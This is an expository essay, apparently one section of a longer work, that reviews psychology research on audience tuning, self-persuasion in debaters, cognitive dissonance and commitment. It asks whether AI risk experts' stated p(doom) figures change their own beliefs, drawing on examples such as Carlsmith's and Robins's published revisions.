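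Expertise does not always have this effect. *Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009), an earlier review with the same main title, describes an experiment in which students wrote an assessment of an employee for either a student temp or a member of the company's board, who had more experience in judging employees. Both groups fitted their message to their audience, but only those who wrote to the temp showed the bias in memory. They also trusted the temp more than the other students trusted the board member, on a scale that included how close they wanted to be to him and how far they relied on his judgment.

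These results are compatible if people need to feel some connection with an expert before they adopt her view. But the results also make the theory hard to refute, because if an expert has no effect, one can always say that participants didn't trust her enough. The researchers measured trust separately from the memory test, which helps with this problem.

*Relational Motives Driving Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* varied how much participants wanted to get along with the listener. Only those with a desirable listener fitted their messages to his attitude, and only they showed the bias in recall. In the experiments with out-group listeners, by contrast, people adjusted their message, perhaps out of politeness, and then disregarded it. Someone who dislikes her audience may therefore not adjust her message at all.

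### Several listeners, and listeners who disagree

A larger audience can change a speaker's memory even if she says nothing. In a 2007 experiment by Higgins, Echterhoff and others, people who learned one listener's attitude showed the bias only if they wrote a message, as in 1978. When three listeners held the same attitude, people showed the bias without writing a message. Three people who agree are better evidence than one, so this result fits the view that participants were partly learning from their listeners. It also suggests that an expert in a laboratory where everyone says 50% could move toward 50% without stating a figure.

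The size of the audience alone is not always enough to produce the bias. The 2009 review by Echterhoff and colleagues describes another experiment with three listeners, in which participants could not be sure that their message had worked. Participants showed the bias only after learning that the listeners had identified the person correctly.

Most experts also speak to people who disagree with each other. In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) asked 151 Columbia University students to describe a man called James to two listeners, one who liked him and one who disliked him. The students wrote each listener a separate message, adjusted to that listener's opinion of him. About ten minutes after the second message, they learned that one listener had identified James and the other had not.

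The speakers' recall leaned toward the view of the listener who had succeeded. It averaged 0.66 when the successful listener liked James and −0.01 when the successful listener disliked him, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The order of the messages made no significant difference. If the same is true of experts, a researcher who gives a low figure to sceptics and a high one to worried colleagues might find her own view drifting toward the figure she gave whichever group seemed to understand her.

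Unlike in earlier experiments, the tone of the messages did not explain the bias. Pinelli and colleagues suggest that writing two opposite messages is like writing none, so the students relied directly on the listener who had got it right. If so, the bias reflects trust in a listener more than belief in what one has said. The researchers did not measure trust, and they acknowledge that news of one listener's success may simply have brought that listener to mind.

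Their results on delay were also weaker than those of the 1978 study. When 109 of the students tried to recall the description again a week later, their listeners no longer affected what they recalled. With so few people, the study had only about a 60% chance of detecting the original effect even if it had not faded at all. But a lasting change should have left some sign, and the estimated effect was close to zero. These students had also written a first recall in the laboratory, whereas the 1978 participants who waited two weeks had not.

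In a 1991 experiment by McCann, Higgins and Fondacaro, participants wrote descriptions of a person to two listeners with opposed views, 15 minutes apart. A week later, their opinion of that person was closer to the view of the listener they had written to last. In a 2020 study with a similar interval between messages, Mata and Semin tested memory after each message and found that neither the first nor the last listener had more influence on it. It is therefore uncertain how long the effect of one message lasts once a speaker has addressed someone else.

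### How solid is the effect?

Researchers have found the effect many times. According to the 2009 review, it also occurs when people describe a small group or someone they have watched on video. In one experiment, students witnessed an incident and then described it to another student who had an opinion of the suspects. Their own memory moved toward that opinion, and more so when the other student had a similar academic background.

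The size of the effect is less certain. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll assumed that listeners' attitudes would shift recall by about 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect for social psychology, and so planned for about 16 students in each group. Groups this small give very imprecise estimates and tend to make published effects look too large, because a small study reaches significance only when its estimate happens to be high. The later experiment with two listeners had more than twice as many students per group and found an effect about a third as large, but having two listeners could also have weakened the effect.

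Suspicious participants are another problem. Pinelli and colleagues excluded 36 students, almost a fifth of the participants, who saw through the procedure or doubted that the listeners existed. This is reasonable because people can't share a view with a listener they think is invented. But people who accept the cover story may also be more willing to accept a listener's opinion.

Most of the experiments described here have Higgins or Echterhoff as an author. Todorov and Constantine Sedikides also found audience effects in studies of their own, so the evidence does not come from a single group. Still, the claim that trust is what matters rests mainly on work by the people who proposed it, and independent researchers have a stronger reason to look for failures.

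*If you agree with me, it must be true* (Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff, 2026) reports four experiments with larger samples, totalling 1,342 people. The researchers preregistered the fourth, publishing their plan before they collected the data. The experiments examined the effects of someone agreeing with a choice a person had already made. Participants repeatedly chose between two job applicants with similar qualifications, then learned whether a partner, actually a computer program, had agreed. Later they quickly decided which traits fitted each applicant's photograph.

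People whose partner had agreed felt more shared reality with him. They also distinguished more sharply between the applicants, giving more positive traits to those they had chosen and more negative ones to those they had rejected. If agreement had only made their impressions easier to recall, they should also have been faster, but they were not consistently so. In the third experiment, the sharper distinction appeared only for traits relevant to hiring. The partner had given no reasons and the participants had learned nothing new about the applicants, so agreement alone made their judgments more one-sided.

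### From a stranger to a probability

None of these experiments measured a probability, and the effect could be weaker for an expert stating her p(doom) than for a student describing Michael. The student starts with no opinion of him, reads about him for a few minutes and has nothing at stake, whereas the expert may have defended the same figure for years and can check her notes if she forgets why she chose it.

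Memory is also only indirectly related to belief. Echterhoff and his co-authors measured recall in 2005 partly because people who suspect bias can correct a judgment more easily than a memory. A probability is a judgment, so an expert who remembers lowering her figure for a committee can raise it again, as Todorov's participants seem to have done with their impressions. But the 1991 experiment found a shift in opinions as well as recall, so judgments can also be affected.

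We can add the effect to the earlier model of shading to see what it would do to a probability. With *c* and *r* again standing for the speaker's credence and stated figure in log-odds, suppose that afterwards her credence moves a fraction β (beta) of the way toward what she said:

new credence = c + β(r − c).

If β is 0, speaking doesn't change her credence, and if β is 1, she fully believes the figure she gave. The experiments offer a very rough guide to β. With a trusted listener, the difference in recall was usually between two-fifths and four-fifths as large as the difference in the messages. These participants had no earlier opinion, so β should be lower for an expert. A researcher with a credence of 30% who shades as before, with λ = 0.25, tells colleagues whose credence is 50% that the risk is 34%. If her β is nonetheless 0.5, she afterwards believes the risk is 32%.

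A change of two points would be too small to detect in the records of any real expert, but she talks to her colleagues often. With these values, each conversation closes a tenth of the remaining gap between her credence and theirs, so after ten conversations her credence would be about 43%. Each figure she stated would have been close to her credence at the time, so she might not notice the change. This assumes that the effect adds up when someone repeats herself to the same people, which none of the experiments above tested. She might instead remember her first figure and repeat it.

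### Trusted peers and distrusted audiences

According to shared-reality theory, people turn to others when they are uncertain, so those who feel sure of their judgment should be hard to sway. In a second experiment, Kopietz and colleagues gave 74 students false feedback on how well they judged other people. Students told they were below average fitted their message to the listener, and their memory then shifted to match it, while those told they were above average did not fit their message to the listener. By analogy, an expert who feels sure of a 30% estimate should tell every audience 30% and go on believing it.

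However, someone can study a subject for a long time and still feel unsure about it. The psychologist Leon Festinger argued in 1950 that people depend more on others' agreement when they have less physical evidence to check a belief against. Nobody can check an extinction forecast, so even a leading specialist may rely heavily on what her peers think. If Paul Christiano's credence varies between 33% and 66% from day to day, as his description of his own figures suggests, he has some of the uncertainty that the theory requires.

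For an expert who trusts her peers, the prediction therefore depends on whether they agree with her. If they do, her figure should stay the same and her confidence in it should rise, as happened with the participants whose partner approved of their choices. Higgins et al. describe a related result in which strangers who discussed ambiguous pictures online became more certain of what the pictures showed if they felt that they and their partner had the same thoughts. If her peers disagree and she is unsure of her estimate, her stated figure should move toward theirs, and she should come to believe part of what she says unless they reject even the adjusted figure.

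The theory predicts that an expert's credence should stay the same when she addresses an audience she distrusts, even if her words change. A researcher who tells a committee 17% out of politeness, or because her employer asked her to, should return to about 34% when she next speaks to her colleagues. The largest shading in the earlier example would then have the least lasting effect, because she is unlikely to trust the audience furthest from her own view. If she has already committed herself, she may instead spend the hearing preparing a defence, which could change her belief in a different way.

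The researcher's distrust of the committee may not protect her completely. In the third Cologne experiment, students who heard that a trainee hairdresser had identified Michael trusted the trainee about as much as they trusted a fellow student who had done so, and their recall showed some sign of bias toward the trainee's view (p = 0.07). A committee that questions the researcher carefully and repeats her argument back correctly might also win her trust, which would make her more likely to leave the hearing believing something closer to 17%.

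## How arguing for a position or committing to it in public changes belief

A researcher who distrusts a committee may still come to believe part of what she tells it, because stating and defending a figure can change her belief even without a shared reality with her listeners. To defend 17%, she has to collect reasons for a low figure, and those reasons may persuade her too. If she knows she doesn't believe the figure, the discomfort of stating it may push her to change her mind. Once the figure is on the record, she may also give less weight to evidence against it.

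### Debaters who do not choose their side

*Self-persuasion* means coming to believe a position by arguing for it. It is hard to detect outside the laboratory because people usually argue for what they already believe. But in competitive debating, the organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) used this random assignment to study 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online.

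In each round the organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement. Two teams of two argued for it and two teams argued against it. The teams had 15 minutes to prepare, could not look anything up, and then debated for about an hour. The researchers surveyed the debaters at the start of the tournament, after they prepared, and after the debate but before they heard who had won.

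The surveys asked debaters for two kinds of probability. One was the chance that a factual statement useful to one side was true. One such statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area of passport-free travel had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The other was the chance that teams supporting the motion would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. Leaving out the debater's own room meant she was judging the strength of the case, not her own skill.

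The researchers paid for accuracy. A debater who gave a statement the probability *G* won a cash prize with probability

1 − (X − G)²,

where *X* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This is one minus the Brier penalty, so she had the best chance of winning if she stated her credence. The prize was €30 in person, and either €5 or €50 online.

At the start, before anyone knew the motions or the sides, debaters who would be assigned to support a motion gave the same answers on average as those who would be assigned to oppose it. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups' average answers differed. The table gives the difference between them in percentage points.

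| Probability | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that favour the motion | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Supporters win in other rooms (online only) | 6.9 | 7.9 |

These gaps are between two groups that had both moved, so the typical debater shifted by about half as much. Online, the adjudicators, who had no side to argue, also answered the factual questions. Their average was 54.6, between the two sides' averages of 51.5 and 60.5. Near 50%, a gap of 7.2 points is about 0.29 in log-odds, or 0.14 for each side. A shift of 0.14 would turn 30% into 33%.

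In the experiments on Michael, the listener's opinion was itself some evidence of what Michael was like. The debate design avoids this problem because debaters knew their side was drawn at random, so it was no evidence about the merits of the motion. The gap also opened before anyone had given a speech, so preparing a case was enough to change belief.

The debaters had little to gain from misreporting their beliefs out of loyalty to their side, since the answers did not count toward the debate. The payments alone would hardly have stopped them, because under the formula, overstating a probability by seven points lowers the chance of winning by only half a percentage point, worth about 25 cents when the prize is €50. But the gap in factual beliefs was about as large with a €50 prize (8.1 points) as with a €5 one (7.5 points). The gap in confidence about other rooms fell from 9.0 points to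 5.0 with the larger prize, though that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The two sides' allocations barely differed before the debate, and afterwards the gap was only a fifth of a step on a nine-step scale. Fifteen minutes of argument apparently changed people's estimates more than it changed what they were willing to support.

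### After an hour of opposing arguments

The debate did not clearly narrow the gap between the two sides, even though both heard the same arguments. Debaters did listen, and online the number of arguments they could think of for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But the gap in factual beliefs narrowed by only about two points, which could be chance, and the gap in confidence grew slightly. Schwardmann and colleagues had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

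Debating seems to have affected political disagreement more. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched a motion gave the facts favouring it 4.6 points more probability than other debaters did. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Many of them had just argued against their own politics, and the researchers suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep defending their views. But each estimate has a margin of error of about three points, so the decline is less certain than it looks.

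Self-persuasion lasted at least overnight. On the second day of the online tournaments, the researchers repeated the factual questions from the opening survey. The gap was still about 80% as large as straight after the debates, although the debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion since. Anyone who remembered their opening answer and chose to repeat it would have made the gap smaller.

### Why arguing persuades the arguer

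The simplest explanation is that people look mainly for arguments on their own side and don't correct for this. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. The true shares may be larger, because counting arguments leaves out how convincing each one seemed. However, the number of arguments debaters found was not randomly assigned, so belief may also have made supporting arguments easier to find.

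William von Hippel and Robert Trivers have proposed that self-persuasion is useful because a speaker who believes her own case shows fewer signs of nervousness. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment that supports this proposal. People grew more confident about their performance on an intellectual test after learning that they could earn money by persuading others, and people whose confidence the experimenters had raised were more persuasive. At the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

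The factual gap was smaller among more experienced debaters, at about four points compared with ten among those with less experience, but the gap in confidence was about the same for both groups. Practice may teach people to keep the case they argue separate from their beliefs, or those who come to believe their own case may leave debating sooner.

The adjudicators, who are usually experienced debaters themselves, expected the effect. They predicted a factual gap of 10.5 points online, where the actual gap was 7.8, and their predictions about confidence were almost exactly right. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to remove it among debaters, but it may help listeners, who could discount an advocate's belief even when it is sincere.

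Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory experiments. The earlier effects may have been larger because researchers chose especially divisive subjects, and journals may also have favoured large results. The effect on factual beliefs varied by subject. It was more than three times the average for a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but some other motions had no effect.

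The tournaments may also help explain why people in the earlier message experiments could slant a description of Michael for money without coming to believe it. Debaters' beliefs moved even though their motives for arguing had nothing to do with whether the motion was true. But debaters had to give arguments for their side, while slanting a description only takes a choice of words, and giving those arguments may be what persuaded them. This is a guess, because the tournaments and the experiments differed in many other ways.

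### Writing against one's own view

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of *cognitive dissonance* offers a different explanation for why people come to believe what they say. According to Festinger, inconsistent thoughts are unpleasant, and someone who has argued for a position she rejects can relieve the discomfort by rejecting it less. She should change her mind most when she has no other justification for what she said. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 to say this later rated the task 1.8 points higher than a control group, while students paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher.

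Later researchers usually varied choice instead of pay. In the standard procedure, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. The experimenter reminds some students that taking part is voluntary (high choice) and instructs others to write (low choice), then asks everyone's opinion of the fees. The theory predicts that the high-choice group's opinions will move further toward what they wrote because, unlike the low-choice group, they can't blame the experimenter for the essay.

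Many experiments reported this result, but often with about 20 people per group. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, ten students per group wrote about banning alcohol on campus. The reported effect was 2.4 standard deviations, more than five times the typical effect in social psychology. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues based a much larger test on that experiment in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). In 39 laboratories across 19 countries, 4,898 people wrote either against their own view with high choice, against it with low choice, or on a neutral subject with high choice.

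People who had freely chosen to write against their own view ended up with attitudes not significantly different from those of people who had been instructed to. But attitudes did differ between people who had written against their own view and people who had written the neutral essay. The replication therefore failed to find the effect of choice that was supposed to show dissonance, though it still found some attitude change after writing.

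Self-persuasion would explain that remaining change, since people have to think of arguments for an essay whether or not they chose to write it. But participants may instead have guessed what the researchers expected, or been reluctant to contradict an essay they had just handed over. The replication lacks the debating study's safeguard of paying people for accuracy, which isn't possible with attitudes.

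The result doesn't refute dissonance theory as a whole, because a sentence telling people that participation is voluntary may not be enough to make them feel responsible for the essay. Still, in *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries on the replication, Sleegers (2024) concludes that there are substantial concerns about the procedure's reliability and notes that older studies were often too small. For now, there is little reason to think that an expert who volunteers a figure will be more persuaded by it than one whose employer told her to give it.

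### Putting a judgment on record

Committing to a judgment may leave a person's belief unchanged at first. The commitment matters later, when other people disagree or new information arrives.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) reported an experiment in which students had to say which of three lines matched another in length. The task was easy, but on 24 of 36 trials the others all appeared to give the same wrong answer, which came from accomplices or from lights the experimenters controlled. Some students answered face to face, and some answered anonymously by pressing a button. Some also wrote down their own answers before learning the others'. The table shows the average number of times students gave the same wrong answer as the others.

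| What students did first | Errors face to face | Errors when anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each trial | Not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet that they kept | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Even writing down an answer that nobody else would see cut errors by a third. A lasting record cut them much further, but signing it and handing it in did not reduce them any more. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets felt as though others could see them, which would make writing on those sheets a public commitment too. People may also find it harder to abandon an answer while it is still in front of them. Students gave all these answers to the experimenters or the group, so the error counts do not measure what they privately believed about the lines.

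Commitment improved accuracy there because the students' own judgments were right and everyone else was wrong. It reduces accuracy when the new information is good. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, report that people who write down a first estimate make less use of later information and end up with substantially less accurate beliefs.

An earlier paper, *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011), describes an experiment of this kind. In it, 54 people estimated how many peas were in a bowl that held 3,000, and earned more for a closer answer. About half of them first wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded, while the others only looked at the bowl. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average guess had been 2,615 and that such averages were often close to the truth. They could now give a final answer.

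Most of those who had committed themselves would have done better to adopt the hint of 2,615, since only five of the 28 had made a first estimate closer to the true number. Many barely changed their answers. About 28% of their final answers were within 300 of the hint, compared with 54% in the other group, and their average error was 512 peas larger. Some of this difference may have come from having an estimate rather than from committing to it. People who only looked at the bowl may not have worked out a number, so they may have had nothing to weigh against the hint.

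Listeners reward consistency, which gives people a practical reason to stick to what they said. In another of the 2011 experiments, participants estimated how many times the letter *e* appeared in each of two texts, which contained the same number. Some participants knew that another person would see how far apart their two estimates were and choose one of two estimators for a further paid task. Their estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 among participants who were not competing to be chosen. Three-quarters of the people choosing picked the more consistent estimator, but consistency was a sign of accuracy only when participants were not competing. A forecaster who repeats the same figure for years may be equally hard to judge, since she could be doing so because her belief is well founded or because she wants to look reliable.

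In their 2018 article, Falk and Zimmermann conclude that an internal desire to act consistently explains their results well, so reputation may not be the main reason. This fits the effect of Deutsch and Gerard's erasable pad. Even a casual answer can influence later behavior. In the last of the 2011 experiments, people who had answered a hypothetical question about giving to charity later gave €5.38 of a €15 endowment, while people who had not been asked gave €7.63. Almost two-thirds of those who had named a sum gave exactly that sum.

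An audience can also affect what people believe about themselves. In studies published in 1992, Dianne Tice had people present themselves in a particular way, either publicly or privately. The same behaviour changed their view of themselves more when it was public. Presenting themselves publicly also affected how they acted when they did not know anyone was watching, including how close they sat to a stranger and whether they spoke to him. The change was larger if they expected to meet the audience again, drew on episodes from their own lives or could choose what to present. In a later experiment, 51 undergraduates filmed two opposite presentations of themselves, and the one an audience was going to watch influenced them more.

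These results suggest that public statements can change beliefs as well as keep them from changing. But the results may not apply to probability judgments about the outside world. A person who describes herself as outgoing can find true examples in her past, and acting outgoing may help make the description true, whereas stating a probability doesn't affect the facts in this way. The effect of choice in Tice's work also needs a larger test, given the result for choice in the dissonance replication.

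### Beliefs that move and beliefs that stick

Self-persuasion and dissonance both predict that a speaker's credence will move toward her statement even without new evidence. Commitment predicts that her credence will stay near the statement when new evidence arrives. Suppose four researchers start with a credence of 30%. The first is unaffected by what she says. The second argues for 17%, and her credence moves halfway there in log-odds. The third states 30% and then gives new evidence only half its proper weight, again in log-odds. The fourth argues for 17%, shifts as the second did, and then underweights new evidence as the third did. The sizes of these effects are assumptions chosen to show the pattern.

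| Researcher | Credence after speaking | After evidence that doubles the odds | After evidence that halves the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| Self-persuaded | 23% | 37% | 13% |
| Committed | 30% | 38% | 23% |
| Both | 23% | 30% | 17% |

After alarming evidence, the self-persuaded researcher and the committed researcher have almost the same credence, at 37% and 38%. They differ more after reassuring evidence, because self-persuasion toward a low figure makes a researcher's credence too low after either kind of evidence, while commitment makes it too low after alarming evidence and too high after reassuring evidence. Telling the two effects apart would require asking for a researcher's credence before she prepares her case, after she speaks, and after evidence in each direction.

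The debating study covers only part of this sequence. The gap that opened during preparation shows that debaters' beliefs changed. The gap lasted through an hour of opposing arguments, which seems to show that the new beliefs resisted change, but debaters were still arguing for their side during that hour and may have been persuading themselves again. Belief change and resistance to change might also occur together in defensive bolstering, since the one-sided reasons a speaker collects after stating a position could both strengthen her belief and protect it from criticism.

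Commitment might also help against self-persuasion. Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted a unanimous group better when they had first written down their own judgment. A researcher who records her estimate before preparing a case may likewise drift less toward the side she has to argue. But the peas experiment suggests that the recorded estimate could also make her slower to accept a good argument she finds while preparing.

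## Whether voicing an AI risk figure changes the speaker's own credence

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI experts who state a p(doom) change their own estimate as a result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closest. It surveyed the same 89 people before and after a public discussion at Harvard, but they were listeners. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. Hearing arguments may therefore do little to change experts' estimates, though the 89 respondents can't have included many experts.

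The remaining evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from people who published more than one estimate and explained why they changed.

### Published revisions

In April 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note to his report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), raising the figure to more than 10%, an increase of at least 0.75 in log-odds.

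In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had realised fairly quickly after releasing the report that its 5% estimate of catastrophe was too low. The report also gave a 65% probability that people would build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, which implies about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than those odds implied.

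He could have made this correction to his own reasoning without any news about AI. Readers may also have influenced him, but the mismatch he describes was in the report from the start.

Publication doesn't seem to have tied him to 5%. His announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, called the views "rough, unstable" and invited feedback, which left him free to change them. Publishing a probability for each step also made the problem easier to find, because the 5% alone would have given him nothing to divide. Still, he didn't add the note for 13 months. If he remembers the order of events correctly, the published figure was below his credence for much of that time, and anyone who quoted it in early 2022 gave a number he no longer believed.

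Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published an estimate of 3.38% in June 2025 and one of 17.42% about a year later. Both times he started from a series of claims, such as that advanced AI will arrive by 2040 and that nobody will manage to align it. Working through them gave him 37.5% in 2025 and 42.22% in 2026. He then adjusted the result for other considerations:

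- In 2025 he multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) thought the risk was low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed calm.
- In 2026 he dropped the first and last adjustments and took a weighted average, with 40% of the weight on his own 42.22% and 60% on the superforecasters' median of 0.88%.

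Applying the 2025 adjustments to the new starting figure would have given only 3.80%. The new starting figure therefore accounts for about 7% of the rise in log-odds, and the new adjustments account for nearly all the rest. Robins changed the adjustments partly because of events. An AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a call for the US government to help pace AI development. But Robins also decided that some of the old adjustments had always been mistakes. One treated humanity's survival so far as evidence of safety, but it is poor evidence because nobody would be around to observe an extinction.

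Robins's audience may also have affected his estimate. Soon after the first post, the podcast host Liron Shapira, whose own figure was about 50%, took him through the estimate step by step in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. Robins weakened his three adjustments and raised his estimate from 3% to 8%, and Shapira welcomed him into what he calls the "sane zone", which normally runs from 10% to 90%. But Robins added that his gut feeling was still about 5%. When he explained the later rise to 17.42%, he measured it from 3.38% and did not mention the 8%. He may have accepted the new calculation on air without fully believing the result.

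Publishing probably made it easier for Robins to change his mind, because critics could see which assumptions to attack. One reader, a government official, told him in 2025 that he greatly overestimated what top officials know. A year later, Robins withdrew the adjustment he had based on that assumption and called his earlier view politically naive.

However, we know about Carlsmith and Robins because they changed their figures. If publishing an estimate had stopped someone from changing their mind, there would be no revision to study.

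A position may be easier to abandon if it was argued only in private. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes a three-hour recorded conversation in January 2025 between the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Gowers took the sceptical side. The recording was never released. Gowers has since grown more concerned, and now thinks his arguments were the kind that make people who know the subject roll their eyes. We can't tell whether he would have changed his mind more slowly if thousands of people had heard them. Taking on a public role, however, seems to have prompted him to reconsider the risk, because he decided he ought to think harder about it when he agreed to join the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute for mathematicians.

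### How much change to expect

Carlsmith's essay gives a way to check whether a revision is suspiciously large. Suppose a person has credence *c* and thinks later evidence has probability *q* of raising it to at least *x* times *c*. Her expected future credence is then at least *qxc*. If her current credence already reflects her evidence, that expectation must equal *c*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*.

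When his figure was 5%, Carlsmith should have given it at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%. Robins's figure grew by a factor of 5.2, and he should have given an increase that large at most a 19% chance. Neither change is unlikely enough to show that the earlier figure misrepresented the person's belief.

It can also be reasonable to expect one's estimate to rise. Carlsmith describes someone in a boat who is 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead and thinks any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her chance of dying is therefore 8%. If a sign will tell her when there is no waterfall, she should expect to pass the spot without seeing the sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%. But if her estimate jumped to 50% there, she had probably been understating the danger of a waterfall. An AI expert whose figure rises sharply after developments she confidently predicted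 is in a similar position. She may have been shading her figure, clinging to an old one, or, as Carlsmith suspects of himself, failing to imagine the future vividly enough.

### Eight weeks with the other side

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI for their study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, and the 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The participants estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

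| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The gap between the sceptics' and the worried group's medians shrank by about 8% in log-odds. That figure overstates how far the two groups persuaded each other. The sceptics' average fell, moving further from the worried group's. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, a topic that probably came up in the debate.

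Each side could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well. Both groups thought their own peers' future changes of mind would be highly informative about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in those peers' reasoning than a wish to conform. This finding also fits the idea that people give more weight to a view they share with people they trust than to an opponent's view.

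The project is a fairly good test of how people respond to prolonged contact with an audience that disagrees with them. It is a much weaker test of the effect of stating a figure publicly, because everyone both stated a figure and heard objections to it, which left no silent group for comparison. The report gives participants aliases, so they had little public reputation to protect. However, colleagues on the forum could see them make concessions, and the organisers had recruited them to represent a side. The sceptics had also recorded low estimates in an earlier tournament. Their reluctance to change their estimates could therefore come from commitment, but they would have behaved the same way if they had found the other side's arguments weak.

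### Figures that stay the same for years

Shapira's p(doom) was about 50% in 2025 and still 50% a year later, when it appeared in the title of an interview, *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. Hinton's usual 10–20% and Amodei's 10–25% have also stayed the same while AI changed greatly. This stability has at least three possible explanations.

A person who keeps giving the same figure may still have the same credence because alarming and reassuring news cancelled out. In 2023, for example, a forecaster could have become more worried by GPT-4 and less worried by the political reaction to it. Or she may have given too little weight to evidence against her figure after committing to it in public. Or the figure may have become a stock answer, which she gives because people always ask for it, while her actual credence has changed. Carlsmith's 5% was briefly out of date in this way, although he had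 only left it unchanged in a document.

The number alone can't distinguish these cases, partly because it doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is for and against the risk occurring. Someone's thinking could change a great deal while her figure stayed the same, if she said 50% in 2023 because she had almost no evidence either way and 50% in 2026 because she had plenty on both sides.

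An interviewer could test the figure with follow-up questions, such as when the speaker last worked it out, what has happened since that should have raised or lowered it, and what probabilities she gives to the separate steps. Someone with a stock answer will probably struggle to connect it to recent events. A committed speaker is harder to detect, because she may have a ready explanation for why each new development leaves her figure unchanged.

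Some people want their earlier statements to keep their views from drifting. When Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025, he worried that working among like-minded people could distort his views, and felt lucky to have already set out many of them in public. He did not promise to keep them, since his new colleagues might turn out to be right. Outsiders can compare his later statements with this record, but "more than 10%" is a loose reference point because it would remain true if his credence rose from 12% to 40%.

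### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by controlling who speaks and to whom:

1. Each expert gives several private estimates over a week.
2. The researchers randomly assign her to state and defend a figure before a worried audience, to do so before a sceptical audience, or to speak to nobody. They don't tell her what figure to give.
3. A few weeks later, she gives private estimates again.
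4. All the experts then receive the same new evidence and give a final private estimate.

The silent group should also learn what both audiences believe. Otherwise any difference might come from knowing the listeners' opinions rather than from speaking to them. The audiences should not argue back, because their arguments would be new evidence.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for an expert who starts at 30%, using the same assumptions as before. The worried audience is at 50% and the sceptical one at 1%, so she states roughly 34% to the first and 17% to the second. Where speaking changes her belief, it moves her halfway to the figure she stated. Where it commits her to that figure, she gives new evidence half its proper weight. Each cell gives her private credence after speaking to the worried audience, the sceptical audience and no audience, in that order.

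| Explanation | A few weeks later | After evidence that doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Shading only | 30%, 30%, 30% | 46%, 46%, 46% |
| Shared reality with a trusted, worried audience | 32%, 30%, 30% | 48%, 46%, 46% |
| Self-persuasion | 32%, 23%, 30% | 48%, 37%, 46% |
| Commitment | 30%, 30%, 30% | 38%, 38%, 46% |

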